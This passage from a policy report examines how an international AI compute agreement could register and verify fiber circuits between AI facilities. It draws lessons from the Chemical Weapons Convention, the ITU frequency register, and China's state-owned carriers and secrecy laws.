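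Reports of bare strands are harder to match. An official can convert liters to kilograms using the chemical's density, but strands have no fixed conversion to Gbit/s. The fiber owner's report would be the same whether the pair carried one wavelength or 64, so state B would have to get a comparable figure from whoever runs the terminals.

The timing problem with the December shipment would also arise with circuits. If a customer orders an upgrade in December and the carrier activates it in January, one end might report the order and the other the activation. States could avoid this by declaring the capacity installed on a fixed date. Transit would cause errors too. A carrier that hands traffic to another company in a third country may list that country as the destination, just as an exporter may name a country that a chemical only passed through. The OPCW tells states to declare the final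 destination, but the first carrier on a circuit may not know it.

National totals would be a poor basis for comparison even if they matched. Chemical declarations show how much of a chemical moved between two countries, which is useful for a substance that any factory could divert. Verifying an agreement on AI computing requires knowing which buildings are connected. A matching total of 50,000 Gbit/s between two states could include a link between two AI facilities or a thousand ordinary business lines. Operators at both ends would have to report individual circuits, preferably under a shared reference number.

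### How the Convention protects company data

Reporting individual circuits would reveal more about companies than reporting totals. Chemical transfer totals give companies some protection, because a figure for all exports to one country usually does not identify the seller. Plant declarations reveal more, so the Convention has a Confidentiality Annex that governs how the OPCW handles them.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organization to sort confidential data by sensitivity, using uniform criteria. The three grades are restricted, protected and highly protected. In a supplement to its declarations handbook, the OPCW (2008) acknowledges that the state supplying the information has the final say over its grade and how it is delivered. A company worried about a trade secret must therefore persuade its own government, which sets the grade.

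One of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons has used this power. It asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected, and the annual report still lists it only as "a State Party". Under the guidance, officials who explain a transfer discrepancy by email should cite a code and leave out the other country's name. They must send confidential details through a secure system or deliver them by hand.

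Member states have also agreed on procedures for releasing classified information and responding to breaches, which the OPCW (2017) revised. A commission settles disputes over confidentiality under rules that the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW drafted before the Convention took effect.

During an inspection, the state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the state to protect them as long as it still demonstrates compliance. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job.

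Despite these protections, the Annex entitles member states to receive each other's annual declarations, subject to the rules on handling them, so that they can judge compliance for themselves. A similar rule for circuits would give each government a list of its rivals' most important AI links, so states would probably insist that only the treaty body's staff see the end points. The staff could still compare the two reports of each circuit, but other governments would have to trust the staff's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

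### The right to inspect anywhere

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To search for undeclared ones, any member state can invoke Article IX and request a challenge inspection of any facility or location under another member's jurisdiction. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, an American rule notice reposted on vLex, explains that these inspections are meant to resolve questions about possible non-compliance.

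The legal power to inspect is strong, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The nuclear Additional Protocol, by comparison, lets inspectors visit a factory only to resolve a question about a declaration.

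No state requested a challenge inspection from 1997, when the Convention took effect, through 2024. A request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser loses credibility and may face a request in return. The OPCW still trains its inspectors for these visits. The threat of one may discourage some violations, but the record can't be used to measure that effect because it contains no cases.

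Governments did not use the procedure even against Syria, whose declaration of its chemical weapons program was in doubt for a decade. The OPCW instead set up a special team in 2014 to question Syrian officials. By the end of 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved 7. Syria amended its declaration 20 times and added a production facility, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. The OPCW's head nevertheless concluded that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". The team's persistent questioning uncovered large omissions but did not establish that the declaration was complete. Syria's government had meanwhile kept a separate OPCW investigation team out of the country.

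An AI agreement could use a similar right to enter an undeclared building at the far end of a circuit, but it would need different rules. During a challenge inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems. That is reasonable in a chemical plant, where inspectors can still look at the pipes and take samples, but in a data center it could hide most of what they came to see. The schedule is also too slow for circuits. The state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site, while an engineer can disconnect a fiber in minutes and remove a terminal in not much longer. Ten thousand chips are harder to move in that time, especially since inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site while they wait.

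## The International Telecommunication Union: treaty duties that already reach operators

The treaties of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865 and now a UN agency, oblige its 194 member states to impose common rules on telecom operators. The nuclear and chemical treaties also make governments regulate private companies, but neither has rules written for telecom companies. The ITU keeps a register of radio frequencies, which is the closest existing model for an international register of circuits.

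The ITU's basic treaty is its Constitution, which took effect in July 1994. A Convention and two sets of regulations supplement it, and all of them bind the member states. The Radio Regulations govern the use of frequencies, and the International Telecommunication Regulations deal with services and networks that cross borders.

### Which operators the Constitution covers

Under Article 6, a state must follow these rules in the telecom stations it runs itself. It must also "take the necessary steps to impose the observance" of the rules on any operating agency it authorizes that provides international services or runs stations that could interfere with other countries' radio.

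An operating agency is any individual, company or government agency that runs a telecom installation intended for an international service or capable of causing harmful interference with one. A recognized operating agency is one that serves the public or broadcasts, and on which a state has imposed the Article 6 duties. That state may be the one where the agency has its head office or the one that authorized it to operate on its territory. For a foreign operator, these are two different governments, and the definition does not specify which must act. An AI agreement would need to specify this, because otherwise each government could leave the job to the other.

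Article 6 is good evidence that governments will accept a treaty duty to regulate carriers, and an AI agreement could borrow its wording almost unchanged. The Constitution's definitions are less suitable. Its definition of telecommunication covers fiber because it includes optical systems. But fiber does not interfere with radio, so a fiber-only company comes under Article 6 only if it provides an international service. The Constitution defines this as "the offering of a telecommunication capability" between stations in, or belonging to, different countries. The table applies these definitions to the companies that might supply a link between AI facilities, considering only their fiber.

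| Company | Operating agency? | Recognized operating agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier that sells lit service across a border | Yes | Yes, if it serves the public and a state has imposed the duties on it |
| Carrier whose fiber serves only domestic customers | No | No |
| Owner of dark fiber that crosses a border | Doubtful, because the customer does the transmitting | Probably not |
| Cloud company with terminals on its own cross-border fiber | Arguable, because it may not offer the capacity to anyone else | No, if the network is purely private |
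| Cloud company that links two sites in one country | No | No |

Microsoft's fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta falls in the last row. A duty based on the ITU definitions would miss every purely domestic link and many of the same companies that a duty on licensed carriers would miss. An AI agreement would have to define operators by what they do, as the American nuclear rules do, and drop the condition that the service be international.

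The Constitution also does not require anyone to list circuits. The closest provision is Article 38, which makes each state responsible for maintaining the sections of international circuits within its control. A government can hardly do that without some idea of which circuits exist, but it does not have to tell the ITU about them.

Article 34 could help with enforcement because it preserves each state's right to cut off private telecommunications that are contrary to its laws. If a national law required companies to declare circuits to AI facilities, a government could order a carrier to disconnect an undeclared circuit without breaching its ITU duties.

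### Whether secrecy protects a circuit

A carrier might object that telecom secrecy prevents it from reporting a customer's circuits. States agree in Article 37 to take all possible measures to ensure "the secrecy of international correspondence".

The Constitution defines "public correspondence" but not "correspondence" alone. Public correspondence is telecommunication that offices open to the public must accept for transmission, and telecommunication is the sending or receiving of signs, signals, writing, images and sounds. The most natural reading is therefore that correspondence means what people send. The Constitution uses other words for the physical link, such as "channels and installations" and "circuits" in Article 38. On this reading, a carrier that reports a 400 Gbit/s circuit between two buildings discloses no correspondence.

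Traffic records are a harder case because a log of how much data passed between two sites each hour reveals something about the communication itself, even if nobody reads the content. The end points of a dedicated circuit can also reveal that two companies are in contact, much as a telephone bill does. A declaration limited to end points and installed capacity would raise fewer secrecy objections than one that includes traffic.

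An exception in Article 37 would probably cover a declaration in any case. It lets states pass correspondence to "the competent authorities" to apply their national laws or carry out international conventions they have joined, and an AI agreement would be such a convention. An international body may not count as a competent authority, so carriers should report to their own government, and the agreement should expressly allow the government to pass the data on.

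None of this overrides stricter national law. A country's constitution or telecom statute may protect customer records that Article 37 does not, and its government would have to check for such protections before ratifying.

### Agreements among some members

An AI agreement would probably start with fewer than the ITU's 194 member states. Article 42 allows member states, and the operating agencies they recognize or authorize, to make special arrangements on telecom matters "which do not concern Member States in general". Exchanging lists of circuits would satisfy the main restriction, which is that an arrangement must not cause harmful interference to other members' radio services or technical harm to their other telecom services.

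States can conclude a treaty without relying on Article 42, so it would have little practical effect if an opponent argued that rules on the world's largest data links concern every member. The article is mainly useful for rebutting the claim that ITU membership prevents a smaller group from going further. The ITU's Secretary-General may also serve as depositary for such an arrangement, keeping the official text and recording who has joined.

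If a circuit ran from a member of the AI agreement to a non-member country, the treaty body would receive a report from only one end.

### The exemption for military radio

Article 48 of the ITU Constitution covers only military radio, despite its broad title, "Installations for National Defence Services". It says that member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", and it belongs to a chapter of special provisions for radio. Article 6 exempts only what Article 48 covers, so the Constitution does not exempt military fiber.

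The ITU Constitution has never required governments to report any fiber, so they had little reason to seek an exemption for military fiber. The lack of an exemption therefore does not show that they are willing to report it. If a treaty did require reports, they would almost certainly ask for one.

Article 48's limits on its military exemption are more useful as a model. Military radio stations must still, so far as possible, follow the rules on distress calls, interference and the frequencies to be used. If they take part in a service for the public, they must in general comply with the regulations for that service. An AI agreement could apply the same principle to fiber, so that a circuit used for a commercial AI service would stay in the register even if it also carried military data. The national security exclusion in the American nuclear protocol has no such limit, so a similar exclusion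 could take that circuit off the register. But the words "in general" and "so far as possible" are loose, and a circuit register would need firmer wording.

### How the frequency register works

The Master International Frequency Register is the ITU's database of frequency assignments, which are government authorizations for radio stations to use a frequency under specified conditions. ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), a Dutch government site's copy of the Radio Regulations, defines radio waves as electromagnetic waves below 3,000 GHz that travel "without artificial guide". Optical fiber is an artificial guide, and the light in long-distance fiber has a frequency of around 193,000 GHz, so the register contains no fiber circuits.

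Governments' duty to report a frequency assignment depends mostly on its possible effect on other countries. They must report an assignment if it could cause harmful interference abroad, if it serves international communication, or if they want other states to recognize it. They must leave out some common uses, including amateur stations and ship-to-ship radio, according to APT's *Registration of Frequency Assignments in the ITU Master International Frequency Register (MIFR)* (2025), a report that South Asian regulators adopted through the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity.

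Only the government can file a notice with the ITU. As the ITU's *Notification of Frequency Assignments for Recording in the Master Register* (2020) explains, the government names the officials who may use the ITU's secure website, and they submit a notice with the station's technical details. A single notice describing a typical station can sometimes cover many similar stations that use the same frequency in one area. For most ground stations, the notice cannot arrive more than three months before the station begins operating.

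The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau returns incomplete notices. It publishes complete ones in a circular so that the government that submitted them can check the details. The Bureau then examines whether the use fits the international table of frequency allocations and whether the government has completed any required talks with other states. In some cases it also assesses the probability of interference. If the findings are favorable, the Bureau publishes the notice again and enters the assignment in the register. Otherwise it normally returns the notice with its reasons.

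Other governments can object before this stage if the case requires coordination, as many satellite networks do. The Bureau publishes the plan, and each affected state has four months to agree or disagree. A state that disagrees must provide information about which of its own assignments the plan would harm. For several kinds of satellite network, a state that does not reply gives up the right to complain about interference from the new station and undertakes not to interfere with it. Governments therefore have good reason to read each other's filings closely, and the Bureau benefits from their scrutiny without paying for it.

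Once the Bureau has recorded an assignment with a favorable finding, other states must take it into account when they authorize their own stations. The Bureau can still record an assignment that breaks the rules, for information, but that assignment has no such protection. If it interferes with a station that follows the rules, its operator must stop the interference immediately.

### Entries for stations that do not exist

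Governments have an incentive to reserve frequencies and orbits they may never use, because an entry is valuable. The industry calls satellites that exist only in such filings "paper satellites". The Bureau's examination would not expose them, because it checks a filing against the rules and other filings, and a filing for a satellite that nobody has built can pass.

The ITU relies on deadlines and requests for evidence. A government that files before a ground station starts operating gets only a provisional entry. If it does not confirm that the station is in use, the Bureau sends a reminder and may then cancel the entry. A satellite network must come into use within seven years of the first filing. For the main commercial satellite services, Resolution 49 also requires the government to identify the spacecraft and the company that will launch it. If this information is more than 30 days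 late, the Bureau drops the filing.

The Bureau can also question existing entries in the register. According to APT, if reliable information suggests that a station never started operating or has stopped, the Bureau asks the government to explain. The Radio Regulations Board decides whether to cancel the entry. ITU member states elect the Board's members, who serve as individuals.

The request to identify a spacecraft and a launch company would adapt well to circuits, because an outsider can check both facts with another business. A circuit declaration could name the fiber owner, the company that runs the terminals and the landlord at each end, so that the treaty body would know whom to ask.

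However, these procedures are designed to remove false entries. A developer hiding a training run would leave out a real circuit, and neither Resolution 49 nor a seven-year deadline would help anyone find it.

### Why governments file, and why fiber is different

ITU's training slides, *Notification of frequency assignments* (2021), describe filing frequency assignments as both a treaty obligation for governments and a way for them to claim recognition and rights. ITU's *Guidance for Notification for terrestrial services* calls recognition the main objective.

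Suppose two neighboring countries each plan a television transmitter near their shared border. Once the first country registers its transmitter's channel, the second must plan around it. If the first keeps its transmitter secret, the second may choose the same channel in good faith, and viewers on both sides lose their picture. The secret would also be hard to keep, because anyone across the border with a suitable receiver could pick up the signal.

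Unlike radio transmissions, fiber circuits do not interfere with one another, because the light stays inside the strand. An undeclared circuit therefore won't disrupt a foreign government's equipment and alert it that way. A company that registers its circuit gains no protection it did not already have, and it reveals where its most important links run. The frequency register's success is therefore weak evidence that governments would report circuits willingly.

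An AI agreement could give companies an incentive to declare circuits by allowing them to operate several sites as one large cluster only if they had declared the circuits between those sites. It could also treat any undeclared circuit between AI facilities as a violation, whatever it carried. A cloud company that had spent billions of dollars on a lawful cluster would then want an accurate entry to protect its investment. The incentive would not persuade a developer planning a prohibited run, since an accurate entry would expose the run. It would mainly lead honest companies to declare their circuits more completely, leaving inspectors fewer innocent omissions to investigate.

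### Whether the ITU should be the registrar

The ITU has several advantages as a registrar. It already receives technical filings from governments, checks them electronically and follows up on gaps. Almost every country belongs to it, including the United States and China. The American government also remains engaged. In November 2026 it sponsored Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin for a second term, which she won unopposed with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

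The ITU has no inspectors to enter buildings and examine terminals. Its penalties are also weak. A state loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions, but the ITU Constitution sets no comparable penalty for a false filing. States may settle disputes by negotiation or any other method they agree on, and either side can turn to arbitration if that fails. An optional protocol makes settlement compulsory, but only among the states that have joined it.

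The register's own sanction is to cancel a station's entry, which works because the station then loses its protection. Cancelling a circuit's entry, however, would leave the circuit running and make it less visible.

Confidentiality would also be difficult. The frequency register depends on publication, since states cannot avoid interfering with each other's stations unless they know about them. The Bureau puts satellite filings online within 30 days of receiving them. The ITU could set up a separate unit to keep circuit end points secret, but it would have to adopt rules quite unlike those of the frequency register.

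Changing the ITU's treaties would also take years. A state must submit a proposed amendment to the Constitution at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference, the meeting of all members held every four years. At least two-thirds of the delegations entitled to vote must approve the amendment, which then binds only the states that ratify it. The latest conference ended in Doha on November 27, 2026, and the next regular one is in 2030.

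The International Telecommunication Regulations are more flexible. When states revise them, the new version applies provisionally to each state that signs it without objecting, and a signatory that makes no decision within 36 months counts as having consented. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to update its capacity threshold without waiting for every parliament to approve the change. But the nuclear protocol's simpler amendment procedure went unused for 25 years, so an easy procedure alone would not keep the threshold current.

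The regulations themselves are an unpromising place for a new duty because governments have disagreed over them since a 2012 conference split over internet-related provisions. Before the Doha meeting, some members wanted to reopen negotiations and others to end the review process, while the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, opposed new talks. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement gave no details of how members resolved the matter. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes the underlying issue as how far the ITU's responsibilities should extend. A proposal to register private data links would raise the same issue.

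*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities agreed at the Doha conference, which include making submarine cables and land networks more resilient through shared practices, research and technical assistance. The listed priorities do not include a duty to report circuits. An ITU advisory body on submarine cables, which adopted its final report in July 2026, also produced recommendations rather than duties.

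A new treaty body would be a better registrar than the ITU, although it would cost more and would have to hire people who understand optical networks. Circuit records are most useful alongside chip records and inspection reports. If the ITU held the circuit records and another organization held the chip records, they would have to exchange confidential data before anyone could notice that two declared sites had an undeclared link. The treaty body could also send inspectors to check an entry, which the ITU could not do without a new mandate.

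The ITU could still define the shared reference number that circuit reports would need and a standard way to state capacity, since its Constitution already gives it the task of promoting worldwide telecom standards. This would prevent many unintentional mismatches of the kind that arise in chemical trade reports. Limiting the ITU to this technical work would also keep politically difficult questions, such as who may see the register and who may inspect a site, out of an organization whose members already disagree about its role.

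## China's state-owned carriers

The Chinese state controls China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which supply most of the long-distance capacity between the country's computing centers. If China joined an AI compute agreement, its government could easily order them to report their circuits. But the other parties would need some reason to believe a list that a single government had ordered, collected and filed.

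### Who owns and directs the carriers

The carriers' listed companies in Hong Kong and Shanghai are subsidiaries of parent groups owned by the central government. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) represents the government as shareholder. Private competitors are unlikely to appear, because Chinese regulations require at least 51% state ownership of any company that sells basic telecom services.

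The Communist Party's leadership chooses the carriers' top executives and sometimes moves them from one carrier to another. In 2015 the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swapped jobs, and in 2019 Yang Jie moved from chairman of China Telecom to chairman of China Mobile. The carriers compete for customers, but they are less independent of each other than private companies would be.

China Comservice builds much of the carriers' network. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its shareholders include the parents of all three carriers, and China Telecom's parent controls it. Domestic telecom operators provided about 53% of its revenue in 2025. A treaty body that checked a Chinese carrier's circuit list against the builder's records would therefore often be comparing two sets of records from the same group.

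The carriers also own AI chips. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives the company's own AI computing capacity as 70.8 EFLOPS (70.8 × 10^18 operations per second), or about 71,500 H100s at the MIRI draft treaty's conversion rate. China Telecom has four clusters of 10,000 chips each and is building a new backbone to connect computing centers. The case for including carriers was that they could contradict a chip owner who left out a site, but at these clusters the carrier is itself the chip owner.

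### What the industry ministry already requires

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the carriers and plans the industry's growth. In 2025, MIIT, the state planning agency and the National Data Administration ordered a national census of computing facilities. The local order from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), shows how a declaration duty works. It went to carriers, data center operators and cloud companies, and covered facilities that were planned, under construction or already running.

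Companies had to report the number of chips, the share made in China, and the racks and computing capacity at each facility, all as of the end of March 31, 2025. They were primarily responsible for accuracy and could not normally change a figure after submitting it. The listed items do not include the capacity of links between sites, but adding a column for circuits would be a small change. The fixed date would also prevent some of the timing mismatches found in chemical trade reports. The ban on changes is less suitable for a treaty because companies need to correct honest errors.

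MIIT also directs how the facilities connect. Its notice *工业和信息化部关于印发《算力互联互通行动计划》的通知* (2025), which issues a plan to link computing centers, is addressed to the three carriers, among others. The plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for standard identifiers for public computing resources by 2026 and for nearly all such resources to be connected on common standards by 2028. Such identifiers could help two operators report the same circuit under one reference number. However, the plan covers public computing power, meaning capacity offered to outside users, so a developer's private cluster could fall outside it.

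A national platform already monitors many of the computing centers. It covered 1,129 facilities, according to a government report summarized in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a screen at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen that shows the centers' capacity and workload in real time. The platform covers 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity.

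The remaining 28%, roughly 530,000 PFLOPS, is outside the government's monitoring system. If the figures use the same numerical precision as the MIRI conversion, this is equivalent to more than 500,000 H100s. Some of this capacity probably appears in the census, but the gap suggests that even a government with this much authority would need time to compile a complete register.

China probably has a better view of cross-border circuits than of domestic ones, because international traffic must pass through gateways that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has approved and the state-owned carriers run. Inside the country, large cloud companies also run their own terminals over leased fiber. China would therefore have to extend the declaration duty beyond the three state-owned carriers, as the United States would have to extend it beyond its own carriers.

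### The national computing network and its capacity

China launched a program called East Data, West Computing in 2022 to move data processing from its crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheap land and energy. The program has eight national hubs containing ten data center clusters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). Wang and Wu report that the hubs held more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026.

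The carriers provide the links and a growing share of the computing. Yicai Global's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that China Mobile planned to raise its spending on computing networks by 62.4% in 2026, to 37.8 billion yuan. China Unicom added more than 9,000 kilometers of backbone cable in 2025 to connect the hubs. China Telecom tested computing links over a live optical network that switches wavelengths in 50 milliseconds. If that becomes a commercial service, a link between two clusters could appear and disappear many times between quarterly declarations.

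Customers can already use the network to combine sites. Fang Lei, of the computing supplier Jiuzhang, described this in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*, a June 2026 item in China Securities Journal printed beside Yang (2026). Fang said that a company building a foundation model could buy capacity from both Jiuzhang and another supplier, then use the two locations together over a fast private network. Fang expects the customer to decide how to divide the work. The carrier would know about the link but might not know that the two sites were training one model.

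Official figures do not show how much capacity connects the centers:

| Official figure | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70 high-speed links around the national hubs | Built in the two years to mid-2026 | End points and capacity |
| 10% improvement in network performance among the hubs | Same period | What "performance" measures |
| 1.143 million kilometers of long-distance fiber cable | End of 2025 | Strands, terminals and use |
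| 938,000 data center racks that the three carriers offer to customers | End of 2025 | Links between the racks' locations |
| 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity | End of June 2026 | Which sites can work together |

The link count, performance figure and computing total come from an MIIT press conference covered in CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). The fiber and rack figures come from MIIT's annual telecom statistics, *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026). None of these figures is in Gbit/s.

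The number of links is a very poor guide to capacity. The 70 links would total 28,000 Gbit/s if each carried a single 400 Gbit/s wavelength, and about 1.8 million Gbit/s if each carried 64.

The government's plans are no more specific. The industry's five-year plan to 2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for direct fiber links at 400 Gbit/s and above, clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and automated monitoring of computing power. It also promises rules on interconnecting computing centers, and these rules could easily include a reporting duty. Its 13 main targets include raising AI computing capacity from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, but none covers the capacity of links between centers.

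MIIT very probably has better data than it publishes, because a count of links would hardly be enough to plan a national backbone. The carriers could supply the rest from their billing and maintenance systems.

### Why outsiders might not believe the declaration

Inspectors would have difficulty with circuits that the Chinese government left out of a declaration, though they could check declared circuits as easily in China as anywhere else. SASAC acts as the owner of all three carriers, MIIT regulates them, and both agencies answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. If the government wanted to hide a link between two military AI sites, it could tell the carrier to omit the link, the builder to keep quiet and the monitoring platform's operator to exclude both sites.

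The five-year plan and the National Data Administration's report give the same figure for computing capacity at the end of 2025. This suggests that they rely on the same count, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the government has checked it.

Outsiders would also struggle to gather evidence. China's Anti-Espionage Law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security even if they are not state secrets. A carrier's engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret circuit could face a long prison sentence. The MIRI draft's whistleblower provision would do little to protect the engineer unless China changed its criminal law.

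A false declaration would still take effort under state control, because engineers, accountants and maintenance crews all leave records of a circuit, and the government would have to keep those records consistent for years. A circuit that crosses a border also has an operator at the other end, often under another government. Domestic circuits are the weak point because they lack this outside check, and China is large enough to place an entire distributed training run inside its borders.

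### When a carrier's conduct is the state's own

A treaty binds the state regardless of who owns its carriers. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China has joined, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse failing to perform a treaty. China could not defend an incomplete declaration by arguing that China Mobile is a separate company or that a Chinese statute prevented disclosure.

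State ownership alone does not make a carrier's conduct the state's under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless one of the rules for attributing conduct to the state applies. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them as a statement of customary law.

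Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using it. If MIIT gave China Telecom the legal power to collect other companies' circuit reports, falsifying those reports would probably count as an act of the state, but selling a circuit to a bank would not. Article 8 covers conduct that the state instructs, directs or controls. The instruction, direction or control must relate to the particular act, so the state's power to appoint China Mobile's chairman does not make every decision at the company an act of China.

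Deciding whether a state-owned company is a public body is hard in practice. In a 2011 dispute over American duties on Chinese goods, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that majority state ownership did not by itself make a company a public body. But it accepted that China's state-owned banks were public bodies, because of evidence that they carried out government functions. A similar dispute over a carrier could take years.

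A reporting duty can avoid most of the argument over whether a carrier's conduct is attributable to China, because the state itself has to file. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice found that the genocide at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent it. Similarly, a missing entry in China's declaration would be China's own failure, even if the carrier's concealment was not attributable to China.

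| What happens | Is the carrier's conduct the state's? | Has the state breached its duty? |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT tells a carrier to omit a circuit | Yes, under Article 8 | Yes |
| A carrier falsifies reports that the law empowers it to collect for the state | Probably, under Article 5 | Yes |
| A manager hides a circuit from MIIT to protect a customer | Probably not | Yes, if the treaty requires a complete declaration. Perhaps not, if it requires only reasonable efforts |
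| A private cloud company hides its own fiber | No | The same |

The last two rows depend on the treaty's wording. If the duty were only to make "every reasonable effort", as it is for private research under the nuclear Additional Protocol, China could answer that it had ordered the carriers to report and that one of them had lied. The other parties would then have to prove that the government knew. If the treaty instead required each state to declare every covered circuit, an omission would be a breach whether or not the state's government knew about it. Clerical errors would also put honest governments in breach, so the treaty should let states correct errors promptly without penalty.

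### Where sovereign immunity matters

Sovereign immunity limits the power of one country's courts over another state and its property. It does not affect whether China has broken a treaty, and it does not stop MIIT from fining a Chinese carrier or a treaty body from questioning the Chinese government.

State immunity could matter if another member sued a Chinese carrier in that member's courts or tried to seize the carrier's property. But most countries deny immunity for commercial activity, and selling transmission is commercial. China long held that states had absolute immunity, but its Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, allows suits against foreign states over commercial activities.

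American law gives a carrier's subsidiary even less protection. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) that a company counts as an arm of a foreign state only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares, and the Chinese government owns the carriers' American businesses through several layers of companies. A state can also set conditions on a carrier's license without suing anyone, as American regulators showed when they revoked China Telecom's license in 2021. Immunity would be a bigger obstacle at embassies and military installations, where a treaty would have to expressly grant inspectors access.

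### Whether Chinese secrecy law would block a report

Under China's State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, secrets can concern defense, foreign affairs, the economy, or science and technology, and the government decides which facts in each field to classify. A circuit that serves a military laboratory would almost certainly qualify as secret. One between two commercial data centers might not, but the revision also addresses data that become secret when combined. A national map of links between AI facilities is a plausible example, even if each link is harmless on its own.

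A carrier that sent such a map directly to a treaty body could therefore commit a crime. But the law allows official bodies to provide secrets abroad under government rules, and the government can declassify information or decline to classify it. If MIIT collected the reports, had the secrecy authorities review them and filed the declaration itself, the law would not prevent China from complying.

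Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. An international organization that receives declarations is arguably neither kind of body, so the ban may not apply to it. Article 36 also directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined. If the state filed the declarations, no company would need to send anything abroad.

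| Route | State Secrets Law | Data Security Law, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier reports directly to the treaty body | A crime if the data are secret and nobody has approved the transfer | Probably does not apply, but the carrier would want approval |
| A carrier gives records to a foreign regulator or court | The same risk | Prohibited without approval |
| The carrier reports to MIIT, and China files the declaration | Lawful after review or declassification | No obstacle |
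| Inspectors ask a carrier for its records during a visit | Officials must approve secret material | Approval in advance would remove the doubt |

The government's list of "important data", which companies cannot send abroad without a security assessment, may restrict carriers further. The five-year plan calls for a national standard for identifying such data in telecom. If the standard covers circuit records, carriers would have another reason to report only to MIIT.

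Filing through the state solves the legal problem but leaves the government free to choose what it discloses. Officials could remove a circuit from the declaration by classifying it before the treaty body knew it existed, much as American agencies can under the national security exclusion in the US Additional Protocol. An agreement would have to limit that power, for example by requiring China to report totals for the circuits it withholds. China would also need to approve inspectors' access to records in advance. Otherwise an engineer could remove the terminal while a request for a port log was held up in a secrecy review.

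### China's record under two treaties

China signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA on December 31, 1998 and brought it into force in March 2002, earlier than any other recognized nuclear-weapon state. China's protocol is much narrower than the IAEA's model protocol. China reports mainly on nuclear exports and on research and manufacturing that involve states without nuclear weapons. These reports help the IAEA look for secret nuclear programs in other countries, but they do not fully describe China's own nuclear industry.

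China was free to choose which measures of the Model Additional Protocol for nuclear safeguards to accept, and it chose a narrow set. This does not show that China conceals what it has promised to declare. The United States accepted the whole model, apart from its security exclusion. If an AI agreement also let each major power select its own measures, China would probably declare its foreign links but little about its domestic circuits, which other states would most want to know about.

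The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it applies the same rules to China as to every other member. China ratified it in April 1997 and declares its chemical plants each year, including state-owned ones. OPCW inspectors have made several hundred visits to the country. The office that handles these declarations and inspections is now part of MIIT, so the ministry that would collect circuit reports already collects industrial data for a treaty body and receives its inspectors.

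This record is good evidence that China can accept routine inspections of commercial industry without treating its secrecy laws as an obstacle, but weaker evidence that its declarations are complete. In recent compliance reports, the US State Department has said it cannot certify that China is meeting its obligations, citing research on toxins and on drugs that could serve as weapons. China rejects the accusation. Routine visits to declared plants could not settle the dispute, and the United States had not requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024.

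### State ownership and secrecy elsewhere

Norway's government owns about 54% of Telenor, the country's largest carrier. As in China, different parts of the government hold the shares and regulate the market. But Norway also has private competitors with their own networks, independent courts, and journalists who can publish evidence that a ministry has lied. These would make a declaration based on Telenor's records more believable than one based on a Chinese state carrier's. Rules that applied only to state-owned carriers would single out Telenor without addressing the main problem, which is how easily one government can silence every source that might contradict it.

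Privately owned carriers can also keep secrets for their governments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, large American carriers secretly helped the National Security Agency collect communications. The public learned of the program from *The New York Times* in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over their help. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand certain customer records and forbid the company to reveal the demand. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, received one in 2004 and could not disclose all of it until 2015.

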